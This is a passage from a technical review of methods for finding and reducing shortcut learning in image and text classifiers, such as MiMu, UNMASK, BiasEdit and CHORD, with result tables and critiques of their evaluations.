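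GMBM adds an encoder for each shortcut during training, so the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of shortcuts, though the finished model is a single network. The first stage may also become less effective as shortcuts are added, because the weights aⱼ always sum to 1, and ten shortcuts with similar cosines would each receive about a tenth. Dwivedi and colleagues tested GMBM with two shortcuts at a time.

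## MiMu: reducing unnamed shortcuts through a transformer's attention, 2025

Last Layer Ensemble, multi-objective training and GMBM all require someone to list the shortcuts first. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for transformers that needs no such list. It trains two models. The source model learns the task under a penalty for overconfident predictions. The target model learns from the source model while the method hides randomly chosen parts of the input from the target model's attention.

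Because the shortcuts are unnamed, MiMu needs other signs that a model relies on them. It assumes that such a model is overconfident and that its attention stays fixed on one region of the input.

### Strong and weak shortcuts

Zhao and colleagues first studied how two shortcuts combine. They trained models on versions of ImageNet-9, a nine-class photograph collection, that contained a background cue, a watermark cue or both. The background was the *strong* shortcut, meaning that models relied on it heavily, and the watermark was the *weak* one, which they relied on less. When the training images contained both cues, accuracy on out-of-distribution images was between the accuracies for each cue alone.

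This can be true even though two misleading cues in UrbanCars lowered accuracy far more than either did alone, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Zhao and colleagues compared models trained on different datasets, while the UrbanCars results describe one model on different test images. The invented numbers below, which give the accuracy lost in arbitrary units, fit both findings.

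| Cues in the training images | Loss when only the background changes | Loss when only the watermark changes | Loss when every cue changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Background | 2.0 | – | 2.0 |
| Watermark | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

In the last column, the loss for the model trained on both cues is between the other two. In the bottom row, changing both cues causes a larger loss than changing either one. The example assumes that a model relies less on the background when the watermark is also available, one of two explanations that Zhao and colleagues suggest. They also suggest that the model learns a third shortcut from the way the two cues occur together.

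The difference in training sets doesn't fully explain the pattern, because a similar one appears in a single model. For their main image test, Zhao and colleagues built IN-9-W by adding a watermark, such as "Copyright" or "Private", to the ImageNet-9 training images. Each class has its own word, which varies in size, colour and position. A large vision transformer (ViT-Large) with standard training scored 77.1% when the background changed, 73.6% when the watermark changed and 74.2% when both did.

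The number of classes may be part of the reason. UrbanCars has two classes, so two misleading cues always support the same wrong answer. With nine classes, they usually support different ones. Suppose the object adds 1.5 to the score of its class, and each cue adds 1 to the class it suggests. If both cues suggest the same wrong class, that class scores 2 and is chosen over the correct one. If they suggest different wrong classes, each scores only 1, so the correct class is chosen. How the test images were made may also matter. Zhao and colleagues describe all three tests as variants of Mixed-Rand, the ImageNet-9 version with random backgrounds, so the watermark test may not have kept the original backgrounds.

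These scores also make it doubtful that the background is always the stronger cue, since the model lost more accuracy in this test when the watermark changed. "Strong" and "weak" therefore describe a cue in a particular dataset, and which cue is stronger can change with how visible the watermark is or how closely it correlates with the label.

### Training the source and target models

The source model's loss includes a calibration term that discourages overconfidence. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

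ECE = Σᵢ (Nᵢ / N) |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here Nᵢ is the number of predictions in bin i. If a quarter of a model's predictions fall in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, that bin adds 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 to the error. Zhao and colleagues report that the calibration term leads the source model to focus on more locations in an image.

The target model then minimises a sum of three terms:

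L = L_lab + λ₁ L_kd + λ₂ L_att

L_lab is the loss on the true labels. L_kd is a *distillation* term, which pulls the target model's predictions towards the source model's. L_att does the same for attention, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

While the target model trains, MiMu hides random attention positions from it, which should prevent the model from depending on one fixed region. The number of hidden positions is 10% to 20% of the input length. Text inputs have at most 128 tokens, so it hides at most about 26 of them. An image has 197 positions, so a 10% mask hides about 20.

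The attention term compares the two models position by position:

L_att = (1/M) Σᵢ |Norm(a′_t,i) − Norm(a′_s,i)|

The attention values of the target and source models at position i are a′_t,i and a′_s,i, and Norm puts them on a comparable scale. The sum covers only the half of the positions where the two models differ most, M in total. Suppose the target model gives four positions weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the source model gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The two largest differences are 0.3 and 0.2, so without further normalisation the term is their mean, 0.25. Reducing it shifts the target model's attention away from the first position.

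But the source model may have learned shortcuts too, and copying its attention would pass them on. Zhao and colleagues try to limit this with *post-hoc calibration*, which adjusts the target model's output scores. For each class k, it fits two numbers, A_k and B_k, that turn the score f_k into a probability:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(A_k f_k + B_k))

It chooses them to minimise −[y_k log p_k + (1 − y_k) log(1 − p_k)], where y_k is 1 if the example belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

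This calibration loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. If the wrong class has a probability of 0.95, the loss is −log 0.05 = 3.00, compared with −log 0.45 = 0.80 if the probability is 0.55. Lowering the first probability by 0.05 reduces the loss by 0.69, while the same change to the second reduces it by 0.11.

Post-hoc calibration can also change the predicted class, because each class has its own A_k and B_k. For example, suppose a model scores "paraphrase" at 2.0 and "not a paraphrase" at 1.8, with A_k = −1 for both. If B_k is 0.5 for the first class and 0 for the second, the probabilities before rescaling are 0.82 and 0.86, so the prediction changes to "not a paraphrase". Calibration can therefore make a model favour one answer less often, but it doesn't by itself change which parts of the input produced the scores.

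### Calibration and self-distillation as remedies

Overconfidence is an imperfect sign of a shortcut, since a well-calibrated model can rely on one completely. On the MNLI training pairs where the word-overlap rule applies, it is right about 89% of the time. A model that followed the rule with 89% confidence would be calibrated on those pairs but would still get only half of HANS right. If a watermark matches the class in every training image, a model could rely on it with complete confidence and still be calibrated on those images.

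Results for BERT-base from Utama and colleagues also show a loose connection. The table gives the percentage calibration error on the matched part of MNLI, whose texts come from the same domains as the training data, and the percentage accuracy on HANS.

| Training method | Calibration error | HANS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 9.0 | 61.1 |
| Product of experts | 7.7 | 69.2 |
| Product of experts, learned weight | 9.9 | 64.9 |
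| Confidence regularisation | 5.4 | 69.1 |

The learned weight improved accuracy on HANS by almost four points but worsened calibration. Product of experts and confidence regularisation had almost the same accuracy on HANS but quite different calibration errors. Lowering confidence may still help when a method does it selectively. Confidence regularisation does this for the examples that a bias-only model can solve, but MiMu has no bias-only model to select them.

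Distillation can help even without a calibration term. Utama and colleagues found that *self-distillation*, which is confidence regularisation without the softening step, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 64.4% with no information about word overlap. MiMu also trains a second model on the predictions of a first, so part of its gain may come from distillation itself. Zhao and colleagues did not compare MiMu with plain self-distillation, which would have separated this part from the rest of the gain.

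On MNLI, both of MiMu's models were better calibrated than BERT with standard training. On HANS, every model's calibration error fluctuated during training, although the target model's was lower overall.

### Results on text

The text experiments used BERT-base, either trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, or trained on the Quora question pairs and tested on PAWS. In the table below, the figures for the other methods come from *HuaSLIM* (Ren and Xiong, 2023). Zhao and colleagues took their comparison figures from the same paper but left out its own method, HuaSLIM, which the table adds. The last column is the mean of the two PAWS scores. All figures are percentages.

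| Method | MNLI, matched | HANS | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, non-paraphrases | PAWS, mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 84.2 | 61.5 | 85.2 | 23.2 | 54.2 |
| Sample reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 89.2 | 50.6 | 69.9 |
| Product of experts | 82.9 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 49.9 | 60.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.5 | 69.1 | 91.0 | 19.8 | 55.4 |
| HuaSLIM | 84.7 | 70.1 | 91.0 | 52.7 | 71.9 |
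| MiMu | 83.2 | 70.7 | 69.8 | 54.6 | 62.2 |

MiMu scores highest on HANS, 9.2 points above standard training. The three methods in the middle of the table use a bias-only model built around word overlap, so matching them without that information would be an achievement. But MiMu leads reweighting by only 1.5 points. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much their scores vary between runs, while Utama and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.6 points on HANS over five runs. The gain over standard training is large compared with that variation, but the ranking among the better methods is uncertain.

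MiMu's results on PAWS are less favourable. It raised accuracy on non-paraphrases from 23.2% to 54.6% but lowered accuracy on paraphrases from 85.2% to 69.8%. Some of the change may therefore come from answering "not a paraphrase" more often, which post-hoc calibration could also produce. The mean of the two accuracies still rose by eight points, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Reweighting did better overall, improving accuracy by 27 points on non-paraphrases and 4 on paraphrases.

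The claim that MiMu improves robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy is only partly right. Accuracy rose from 83.4% to 83.8% on the mismatched part of MNLI, which contains texts from other domains, but fell by one percentage point on the matched part, slightly more than with reweighting.

The comparison itself also has problems. The row for standard training in Zhao and colleagues' table is identical to the one from Ren and Xiong, so MiMu's gains are measured against another group's training run. The PAWS scores for product of experts and confidence regularisation come from an even earlier paper by Utama and colleagues, which had a different baseline. Against that baseline, confidence regularisation lost 5.9 points on paraphrases and gained 10.0 on non-paraphrases. Zhao and colleagues subtract the newer baseline instead, which reverses the apparent effect to a gain of 5.8 on paraphrases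 and a loss of 3.4 on non-paraphrases.

The test pairs may also differ. Zhao and colleagues list 8,000 PAWS pairs, but the Quora-based development set from Zhang and colleagues has 677. Zhang and colleagues also made a set from Wikipedia sentences. If MiMu's scores come from the Wikipedia pairs and the others from the Quora pairs, the PAWS columns aren't comparable.

Even if every score were comparable, these tests would provide little evidence about removing *multiple* shortcuts. PAWS tests only word overlap. HANS covers three related rules, but Zhao and colleagues report only MiMu's overall average, which could hide large differences between them. With confidence regularisation, for example, Utama and colleagues found that HANS accuracy rose by 13.8 points on subsequence pairs and 9.3 on constituent pairs, but by only 0.9 on general word-overlap pairs.

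Zhao and colleagues report no result for any text shortcut outside the word-overlap family, although FEVER offers a test of one. In FEVER, a model checks a claim against evidence and can take a shortcut by judging the claim's wording alone. Ren and Xiong also tested their method, HuaSLIM, on a version where the wording no longer predicts the answer, and it raised BERT's accuracy from 55.3% to 61.7%.

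### Results on images

The image experiments used ViT-Large, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. IN-9-W has 45,395 training images and 4,185 test images. A second dataset, IN-200-W, has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, and each class has its own invented web address as a watermark. Its three out-of-distribution tests use objects on new backgrounds, drawings, cartoons and other renditions from ImageNet-R, and the same renditions with another class's web address added.

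The table gives accuracy in percent. The two partial versions of MiMu are the source model alone and the target model trained without the source model's calibration step.

| Method | IN-9-W, background | IN-9-W, watermark | IN-9-W, both | IN-200-W, background | IN-200-W, renditions | IN-200-W, renditions and watermark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 77.1 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 38.2 |
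| JTT | 77.3 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 62.6 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| DebiAN | 77.1 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 62.1 | 38.7 | 38.1 |
| Source model only | 79.5 | 80.7 | 77.9 | 63.8 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Target without source calibration | 79.7 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 63.2 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| MiMu | 80.2 | 80.4 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 42.5 | 42.1 |

MiMu improved on standard training in all six tests. Calculated from the unrounded accuracies, its gains on IN-9-W are 3.1 points for the background, 6.8 for the watermark and 4.5 for both. On IN-200-W, they are 1.9, 3.8 and 4.0. The published table instead gives 1.69 points for the IN-200-W background, which is the same as the gain for the source model alone.

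No test showed shortcut amplification, and accuracy on images like the training data changed little, falling from 98.0% to 97.8% on IN-9-W and rising from 91.2% to 92.0% on IN-200-W. These results are the best evidence for MiMu, since the method received no description of either cue.

Most of the reliance on shortcuts nevertheless remained. On IN-9-W, the background gap narrowed from −20.9 to −17.6, the watermark gap from −24.4 to −17.5, and the joint gap from −23.8 to −19.1. On IN-200-W, the background gap barely changed, from −29.1 to −28.0.

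The watermark in IN-200-W is also a weak test. Adding another class's web address to the renditions lowered the accuracy of the model with standard training by only 0.6 points, so that model hardly used the watermark on these images. The 4.0-point gain in the last column therefore mostly repeats the gain on renditions without the added address.

MiMu clearly outperforms the other methods, but some of them seem to have had almost no effect. Spectral decoupling and LfF matched standard training to four digits on both single-cue tests of IN-9-W, although spectral decoupling had nearly halved ResNet-50's joint gap on UrbanCars. The training settings may have kept these methods from changing a large pretrained transformer much, in which case the comparison underrates them.

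Zhao and colleagues did not compare MiMu with Last Layer Ensemble, from Li and colleagues. They limited the image baselines to methods without prior knowledge of the shortcuts, which excludes it. But they did not apply this limit to text, where three of the baselines target word overlap directly. Including Last Layer Ensemble would have shown how much accuracy a user loses by not naming the shortcuts.

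MiMu also leaves out UrbanCars, on the grounds that the benchmark's images are fully artificial, with objects of fixed size in fixed positions. MiMu's watermarks vary in size, colour and position, which makes them more realistic in that respect. However, they are also planted cues, and UrbanCars would have allowed a direct comparison with earlier methods.

### The contribution of each half

On images, either half of MiMu alone achieved between 58% and 106% of the full gain, depending on the test, and usually more than 80%, so the two halves must overlap considerably in what they do. The source model alone did slightly better than full MiMu on the IN-9-W watermark, with 80.7% against 80.4%. With 4,185 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the order of full MiMu and its two halves on IN-9-W could easily change in another run.

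The source model achieves most of the improvement on images without random masking or attention alignment, which matters for the claim that MiMu works through attention. A penalty on overconfidence in ordinary training might therefore be enough for many purposes.

For text, by contrast, the target half contributes more than the source half. On HANS, the source model alone scored 65.5% and the target model without source calibration scored 68.8%, compared with 70.7% for full MiMu. Plain self-distillation might account for some of the target half's gain.

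On PAWS, neither half of MiMu raised the mean score on its own. The source model scored 82.1% on paraphrases and 21.0% on non-paraphrases, both slightly below standard training. Without source calibration, the target model scored 59.3% and 43.9%. Each model's two scores average about 51.6%, compared with 54.2% for standard training and 62.2% for the full method. The halves may depend on each other in this task, but without repeated runs, chance is hard to rule out.

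### Choosing the size of the mask

According to Zhao and colleagues, the model can continue to rely on strong shortcuts if the mask hides too few positions, but can't learn the core feature if it hides too many. They tried several mask sizes on MNLI and IN-9-W and found that masking 20% of tokens and 10% of image patches worked best.

They judged these sizes at least partly by out-of-distribution accuracy, and they list no separate validation set in which the cues have changed. The test results on HANS and IN-9-W therefore probably influenced the choice, which would make those results somewhat optimistic. Utama and colleagues had avoided this problem for one of their comparison methods by leaving it at its default setting, because test sets such as HANS often have no development set for tuning.

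This kind of tuning also weakens the claim that the shortcuts are unnamed. The algorithm receives no description of them, but the person who chooses the mask size needs a test in which they fail, and no such test would exist for a new dataset with unknown shortcuts. The reported search over mask sizes does not include IN-200-W, so the smaller gains there may better indicate what MiMu achieves without such a test.

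### Whether attention shows where a shortcut is

MiMu's second half depends on a connection between attention and shortcuts, and researchers disagree about how far attention weights explain a prediction. Some can argue that attention controls how information moves between positions, so a position with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to that step. Others argue that a large weight isn't enough to tell what the model does with the information. After a few layers, the vector at one position also contains information from many others, so when the model attends to a patch, it may be using information from other parts of the image.

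Experiments that change a model's attention, or remove what it attends to, provide better evidence than attention weights alone. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) studied text classifiers and found *attention heads* (the parallel attention units within a layer) that focus on shortcuts and push the model towards a label before it has processed the complete input. Selectively switching off these heads reduced the shortcut's effect. This shows that attention can carry a shortcut, though in this case the researchers could identify which heads carried it.

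Ren and Xiong tested whether attention can identify shortcut words. They hid the 5% of tokens that ranked as most suspect on a given measure, then retrained BERT. Ranking by attention raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 63.5%, slightly more than ranking by how often words occur with a label, which raised it to 62.7%. Hiding the words that ranked highest by attention therefore solved little of the problem.

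HuaSLIM's own ranking did best, at 65.1%. It looks for words that matter more to the model than to human readers, using EZ-Reader, a simulation of eye movements in reading, to estimate human attention. This comparison addresses a weakness of using attention to find shortcuts, since a model also attends to words it needs. Removing the step that separates shortcut words from relevant ones lowered the full HuaSLIM method's accuracy on HANS from 70.1% to 66.3%. MiMu has no such step, so its random mask is as likely to hide a position with the core feature as one with a shortcut.

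*Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (2022) applies a similar form of guidance to images. It predicts which patches are visually important and limits most of a vision transformer's attention to them. Because this can discard information about the whole image, the method also adds a connection in the last layer that covers every patch. MiMu masks at random, so it doesn't need a model of visual importance, but it can't target the background.

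A random mask rarely hides a whole cue. If a watermark covers four of an image's 197 positions and the mask hides 20 at random, the chance that it hides all four is less than 1 in 10,000. Over many training steps, masking makes the watermark less reliable, but the model almost never has to predict without any of it.

Texture is harder still, because it covers the entire object. A network that recognises an elephant by its skin and one that recognises it by its outline both attend to the elephant, so their attention maps could look the same. Hiding a tenth of the patches also leaves plenty of skin visible. Word overlap presents the same difficulty in text, because it is a relation between two sentences and most of the shared words remain visible when the mask hides a fifth of the tokens.

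MiMu's 3.8-point gain in accuracy on the renditions in IN-200-W doesn't settle this objection, because the source model achieved 2.7 of those points without the mask or the alignment. Renditions also differ from photographs in shape and detail as well as texture, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of texture. Zhao and colleagues also show selected images and sentences in which MiMu focuses on the right object or words and standard training doesn't. These few examples illustrate the intended effect but can't establish how common it is.

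Other attention-based methods may work better on text. *Robust natural language understanding with residual attention debiasing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced READ, which corrects unintended biases in the attention of BERT-based models. READ's reported gain on HANS is 12.9 points, compared with 9.2 for MiMu. The baselines may differ, and Zhao and colleagues didn't compare MiMu with READ.

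With MiMu, Zhao and colleagues aim to reduce reliance on shortcuts. They consider complete removal impossible in theory, because even images of isolated objects contain correlations between colour, position and label. They also consider cues such as "background" and "watermark" too coarse, because a background's size, colour and complexity could each act as a separate shortcut, as could a watermark's style, wording and location.

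MiMu also worked less well when an image contained two misleading cues than when it contained one. On IN-9-W, its accuracy was 78.7% with both cues changed, compared with 80.2% and 80.4% with only one changed. The researchers suspect this is because MiMu operates on individual tokens and patches, while a single patch can contain information about several shortcuts. For example, if a watermark crosses a forest background, hiding or attending to a patch where they overlap affects both cues.

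## Finding the shortcuts automatically before removing them, 2025 and 2026

MiMu needs no list of shortcuts, but it doesn't identify the cues the model had relied on. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 search for the shortcuts before removing them. The work has three steps: proposing features that predict the label, verifying that the model uses them, and removing that reliance. Each step can fail separately. For example, the search can miss a feature the model relies on or propose one that predicts the label but doesn't affect the model.

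*UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, covers all three steps for text. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes cues for images and removes them without testing the model in between. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHORD, which looks for candidate shortcuts in several networks and tests them in the one it is correcting. *ShortcutProbe* searches only the model's own features.

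| Method | Form of a candidate | Test on the trained model | Removal | Networks in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNMASK | A rule in computer code | Edits that delete the feature | Regrouped or reweighted training data | BERT, RoBERTa |
| BiasEdit | A keyword | None | Edited images | ResNet-18, small fully connected network |
| CHORD | A split of each class into two parts | Correction of the model's features | New last layer | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, BERT, wav2vec 2.0 |
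| ShortcutProbe | Directions in feature space | Part of the search | New last layer | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, BERT |

### Proposing candidates

UNMASK starts with 5,000 training pairs from MNLI. The language model GPT-4o receives them in batches of 40, without their labels, and generates up to five candidate surface patterns per batch. Each pattern comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, for example by checking whether the two sentences share more than two words. This produced 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

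A statistical filter then tests whether each pattern predicts a label, using the *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of the label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent. The ratio must be at least 1.5 and statistically significant on 70% of the examples, and again on the other 30%. UNMASK keeps the ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision.

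On MNLI, three of the ten patterns measured word overlap, six involved negations or words such as "always", and one compared sentence lengths. The ten patterns therefore represent about three shortcuts, all already known to researchers. UNMASK can't find a shortcut that is hard to write as a rule, such as topic or writing style.

The search was less complete on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The incidental feature is a mention of one of eight demographic identities. UNMASK found patterns containing words for six of them but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for the single words most associated with toxicity found only insults.

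BiasEdit uses a vision-language model to list keywords for every image. For each class, it considers keywords that make the class more likely and selects the one with the highest *mutual information*:

MI(Z; W) = H(Z) − H(Z | W)

Z records whether an image belongs to the class, W records whether it has the keyword, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much knowing the keyword reduces uncertainty about the class. On Waterbirds, the search selected "forest" for land birds and "water" for water birds. The search excludes keywords that name the class, so the method relies on the class names to identify the core feature.

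CHORD and ShortcutProbe find candidate shortcuts without describing them in words. CHORD compares each example with the average feature vector, or *centroid*, of every class, then splits a class into examples closest to its own centroid and examples closer to another class's. It repeats the split with features from other pretrained networks, where a cue may stand out more clearly, and with a rescaled version of the model's own features.

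ShortcutProbe looks for features that examples of different classes share when the model gives them the same prediction. If a model labels both a water bird on water and a land bird on water as water birds, the water is a plausible explanation. The method learns K directions, the columns of a matrix A, and projects each feature vector v onto them:

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

It chooses the K directions so that s alone leads to the same prediction and stays close to v. This can capture a cue that has no name, but the directions may mix several cues.

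### Testing whether the model uses a candidate

UNMASK tests a pattern by having GPT-4o edit sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. For example, "The shop is not open" could become "The shop is closed". The pattern's code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. A pattern passes if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01.

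The table shows five of the ten patterns. The changes appear to be for BERT, since the paper reports an effect of less than 3 points on RoBERTa for the pattern that only BERT used. RoBERTa is a later model with the same basic architecture.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability, points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
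| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

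In all, nine patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That row is a poor example, because the pattern is rare and the test had only 27 edited pairs. Its estimated effect is larger than the one in the row above, which passed with 78 pairs. They calculate that the 27-pair test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

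Film reviews support the claim better. Words such as "excellent" strongly predicted the label, but of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test, none passed for BERT, and the average change was below one point. BERT could evidently recognise a positive review without any particular word from the list.

If a feature passes the test, the model uses it, but the feature may not be incidental. On CivilComments, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide whether to treat them as shortcuts.

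The edits also limit how precisely UNMASK can separate the effects of several shortcuts. When a sentence pair contains more than one of the patterns, UNMASK removes them together by default, so each pattern's measured effect is an upper bound on its own contribution. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label, but the rate was lower for edits to inference pairs, at 45 of 50.

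*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model relies on each part of an image by removing one of a ViT-B/16's 196 patch tokens at a time and recording how far the model's confidence in the correct class drops. Removing the token avoids the artificial grey or blurred square that other tests put in its place.

It then compares the influence of tokens inside a box drawn around the object with that of tokens outside it. One score divides the average influence outside the box by the average inside, and the other divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. A value above 1 suggests a shortcut. Suppose 99 of 100 outside tokens each have an influence of 0.001 and the last, on a watermark, has an influence of 0.30. If the inside tokens average 0.01 with a maximum of 0.05, the first score is about 0.4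 and the second is 6.

Kang and colleagues found that the training method substantially changed how much a ViT relied on such cues, even with the same architecture. For many images in some ImageNet classes, several models relied strongly on features outside the object, including watermarks.

Their method detects shortcuts but doesn't remove them, and it can miss some. Much of the carton watermark in ImageNet, for example, would fall inside the box and count as part of the object, as would texture. As with MiMu's random masks, deleting one token may have little effect on a cue that covers several patches. The scores combine everything outside the box, so they don't separate one background cue from another.

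CHORD tests a candidate shortcut by trying to correct for it. Suppose two numbers describe each image, one for the bird's shape and one for the background. Water birds have a shape value of 1 and land birds −1, while water backgrounds have a value of 2 and land backgrounds −2. If the background matches the bird in 95% of images, the water-bird centroid is (1, 1.8) and the land-bird centroid is (−1, −1.8). A water bird on land, at (1, −2), is closer to the land-bird centroid.

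CHORD uses a candidate to split each class into two parts and takes the midpoint between their averages. In the example, these midpoints are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). CHORD then learns how much to shrink each feature so that examples move towards the midpoint of their class. Shrinking the background value to zero moves the water bird on land to (1, 0), the midpoint for water birds. CHORD keeps examples that return to their own class this way as likely members of a rare group.

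The test can filter out some poor candidates, but it fails when there are too many. On CelebA with ResNet-50, adding one random split to the model's own candidate did no harm. When Li, Liu and colleagues replaced the splits from all six pretrained networks with random ones, worst-group accuracy dropped from 89.1% to 75.3%, which is lower than the 84.3% reached without any of the six networks.

### Removing the reliance

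UNMASK can pass the patterns it confirms to several existing methods. Product of experts uses them as inputs to its bias-only model. Deep feature reweighting uses them to define groups, balances the groups for each pattern, then pools the examples and retrains the last layer.

A version of product of experts that also reweights the groups did best on HANS. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's gain is large partly because its baseline was low. Earlier studies had brought BERT to between 68% and 69% with bias-only models built by hand. BERT's final score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs. HANS doesn't measure reliance on negation or sentence length.

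On CivilComments, deep feature reweighting worked better. With groups from UNMASK, it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the published 70.1% for the same method with hand-labelled groups. Groups based on single words raised it to 64.8%, or 68.2% after the statistical filter. With product of experts, however, single words did better than UNMASK's patterns, at 69.3% against 66.0%.

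Verification added little here. Only one pattern failed a stricter test, in which the edits removed that pattern and nothing else. Excluding it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs.

CHORD trains a new last layer on batches in which half the examples probably come from rare groups and the other half are ordinary. It works on vision transformers as well as convolutional networks, as the worst-group accuracies below show.

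| Dataset and network | Standard training | CHORD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 72.6 | 93.1 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 79.0 | 89.4 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 47.2 | 89.1 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 39.7 | 87.4 |
| MNLI, BERT | 68.1 | 75.3 |

Each of these tests scores one incidental feature (background, gender or negation). They support the claim that CHORD can find an unnamed shortcut, but don't show what happens to a second shortcut.

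ShortcutProbe also retrains the last layer. It minimises λL_full / L_shortcut, where L_full is the loss on the full features, L_shortcut is the loss on their projections, and λ is a constant. The ratio falls when the classifier predicts well from the full features and badly from the suspected shortcut. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 67.0% to 74.3%, though the evaluation again tested only the negation cue.

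In a control experiment on chest X-rays, ShortcutProbe still did better with random directions in place of learned ones than it did without the shortcut term, so this kind of gain is weaker evidence that the method found the shortcuts. The method also needs images that the model hasn't trained on. On Waterbirds, the training images gave almost no improvement because the model already classified most of them correctly, which left few mistakes to learn from.

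BiasEdit adds edited images to the training set and then uses standard training. For each original image, a text-guided editor makes one copy with a different cue and the same class, and another with a different class and the same cue. For example, if the class is age and the cue is gender, the editor turns a young woman into a young man in one copy and an old woman in the other.

This can work even when the data contain no counterexamples, in which case group balancing cannot help. In a version of Waterbirds where every training background matched the bird, ResNet-18 with standard training correctly classified 21.7% of birds on misleading backgrounds. BiasEdit raised this to 58.3%. The increase in dataset size explains little of the gain, since a random sample of the new dataset, no larger than the original, did almost as well on average.

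### When the search finds only the stronger cue

A search that returns only one cue per class can miss a second shortcut. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, half of urban cars and half of country cars. The background matches the car's class in 95% of them and a nearby object matches it in 80%, independently of each other. The background has 0.71 bits of mutual information with the class and the object has 0.28, so the search returns only the background.

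The user then adds a copy of each photograph with its background changed to the other type. Suppose the classifier uses a weighted vote. The background initially counts for 3 points, the object for 1.5, and the car's shape for 3.5 in clear photographs and 1 in the 30% that are unclear. After training on the new data, the background counts for 0 points and the other weights stay the same.

| Test group | Original training images | Training images with copies | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
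|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both cues match | 760 | 800 | 100% | 100% |
| Only the background misleads | 40 | 800 | 70% | 100% |
| Only the object misleads | 190 | 200 | 100% | 70% |
| Both mislead | 10 | 200 | 0% | 70% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 70%, but the object still matches the car in 80% of the training images, and the classifier now misclassifies 30% of the images where only the object is misleading. If the object's weight also rose to 4, as expected from shortcut amplification, accuracy would drop to zero in both groups with a misleading object.

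A second search on the new data would find the object, because the background's mutual information is now zero, but BiasEdit searches only once. CHORD could miss the object too, because it takes its corrective examples only from images closer to the wrong class. Before the correction, the background keeps most images with a misleading object closer to the correct class.

BiasEdit's other kind of edit happens to weaken the object cue. If the editor turns an urban car into a country car and leaves the object alone, an object that used to match the car no longer does. With one copy of each kind, the object would match in 60% of all images instead of 80%. The background, which is the cue the search had found, would match in only about 35%, so the edits would overcorrect it. These figures assume that every edit works and changes nothing else.

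### Tests with several cues present

Seo and colleagues tested BiasEdit with two cues. They selected CelebA photographs so that most smiling people were young women and most people who weren't smiling were older men, then trained a model to recognise smiling. They used the two highest-ranked keywords for each class, which were "female" and "young" for smiling and "male" and "middle-aged" for not smiling. In the table, DFA is an earlier method that swaps features between images.

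| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 96.62 | 46.90 |
| LfF | 62.15 | 51.08 |
| DFA | 79.56 | 53.75 |
| BiasEdit | 96.53 | 63.41 |

BiasEdit raised worst-group accuracy by 16.5 points without lowering accuracy on ordinary images, but the worst group still scored 33 points below in-distribution accuracy. Seo and colleagues don't report separate gaps for gender and age, so it is unclear whether the method reduced reliance on both or mainly on one.

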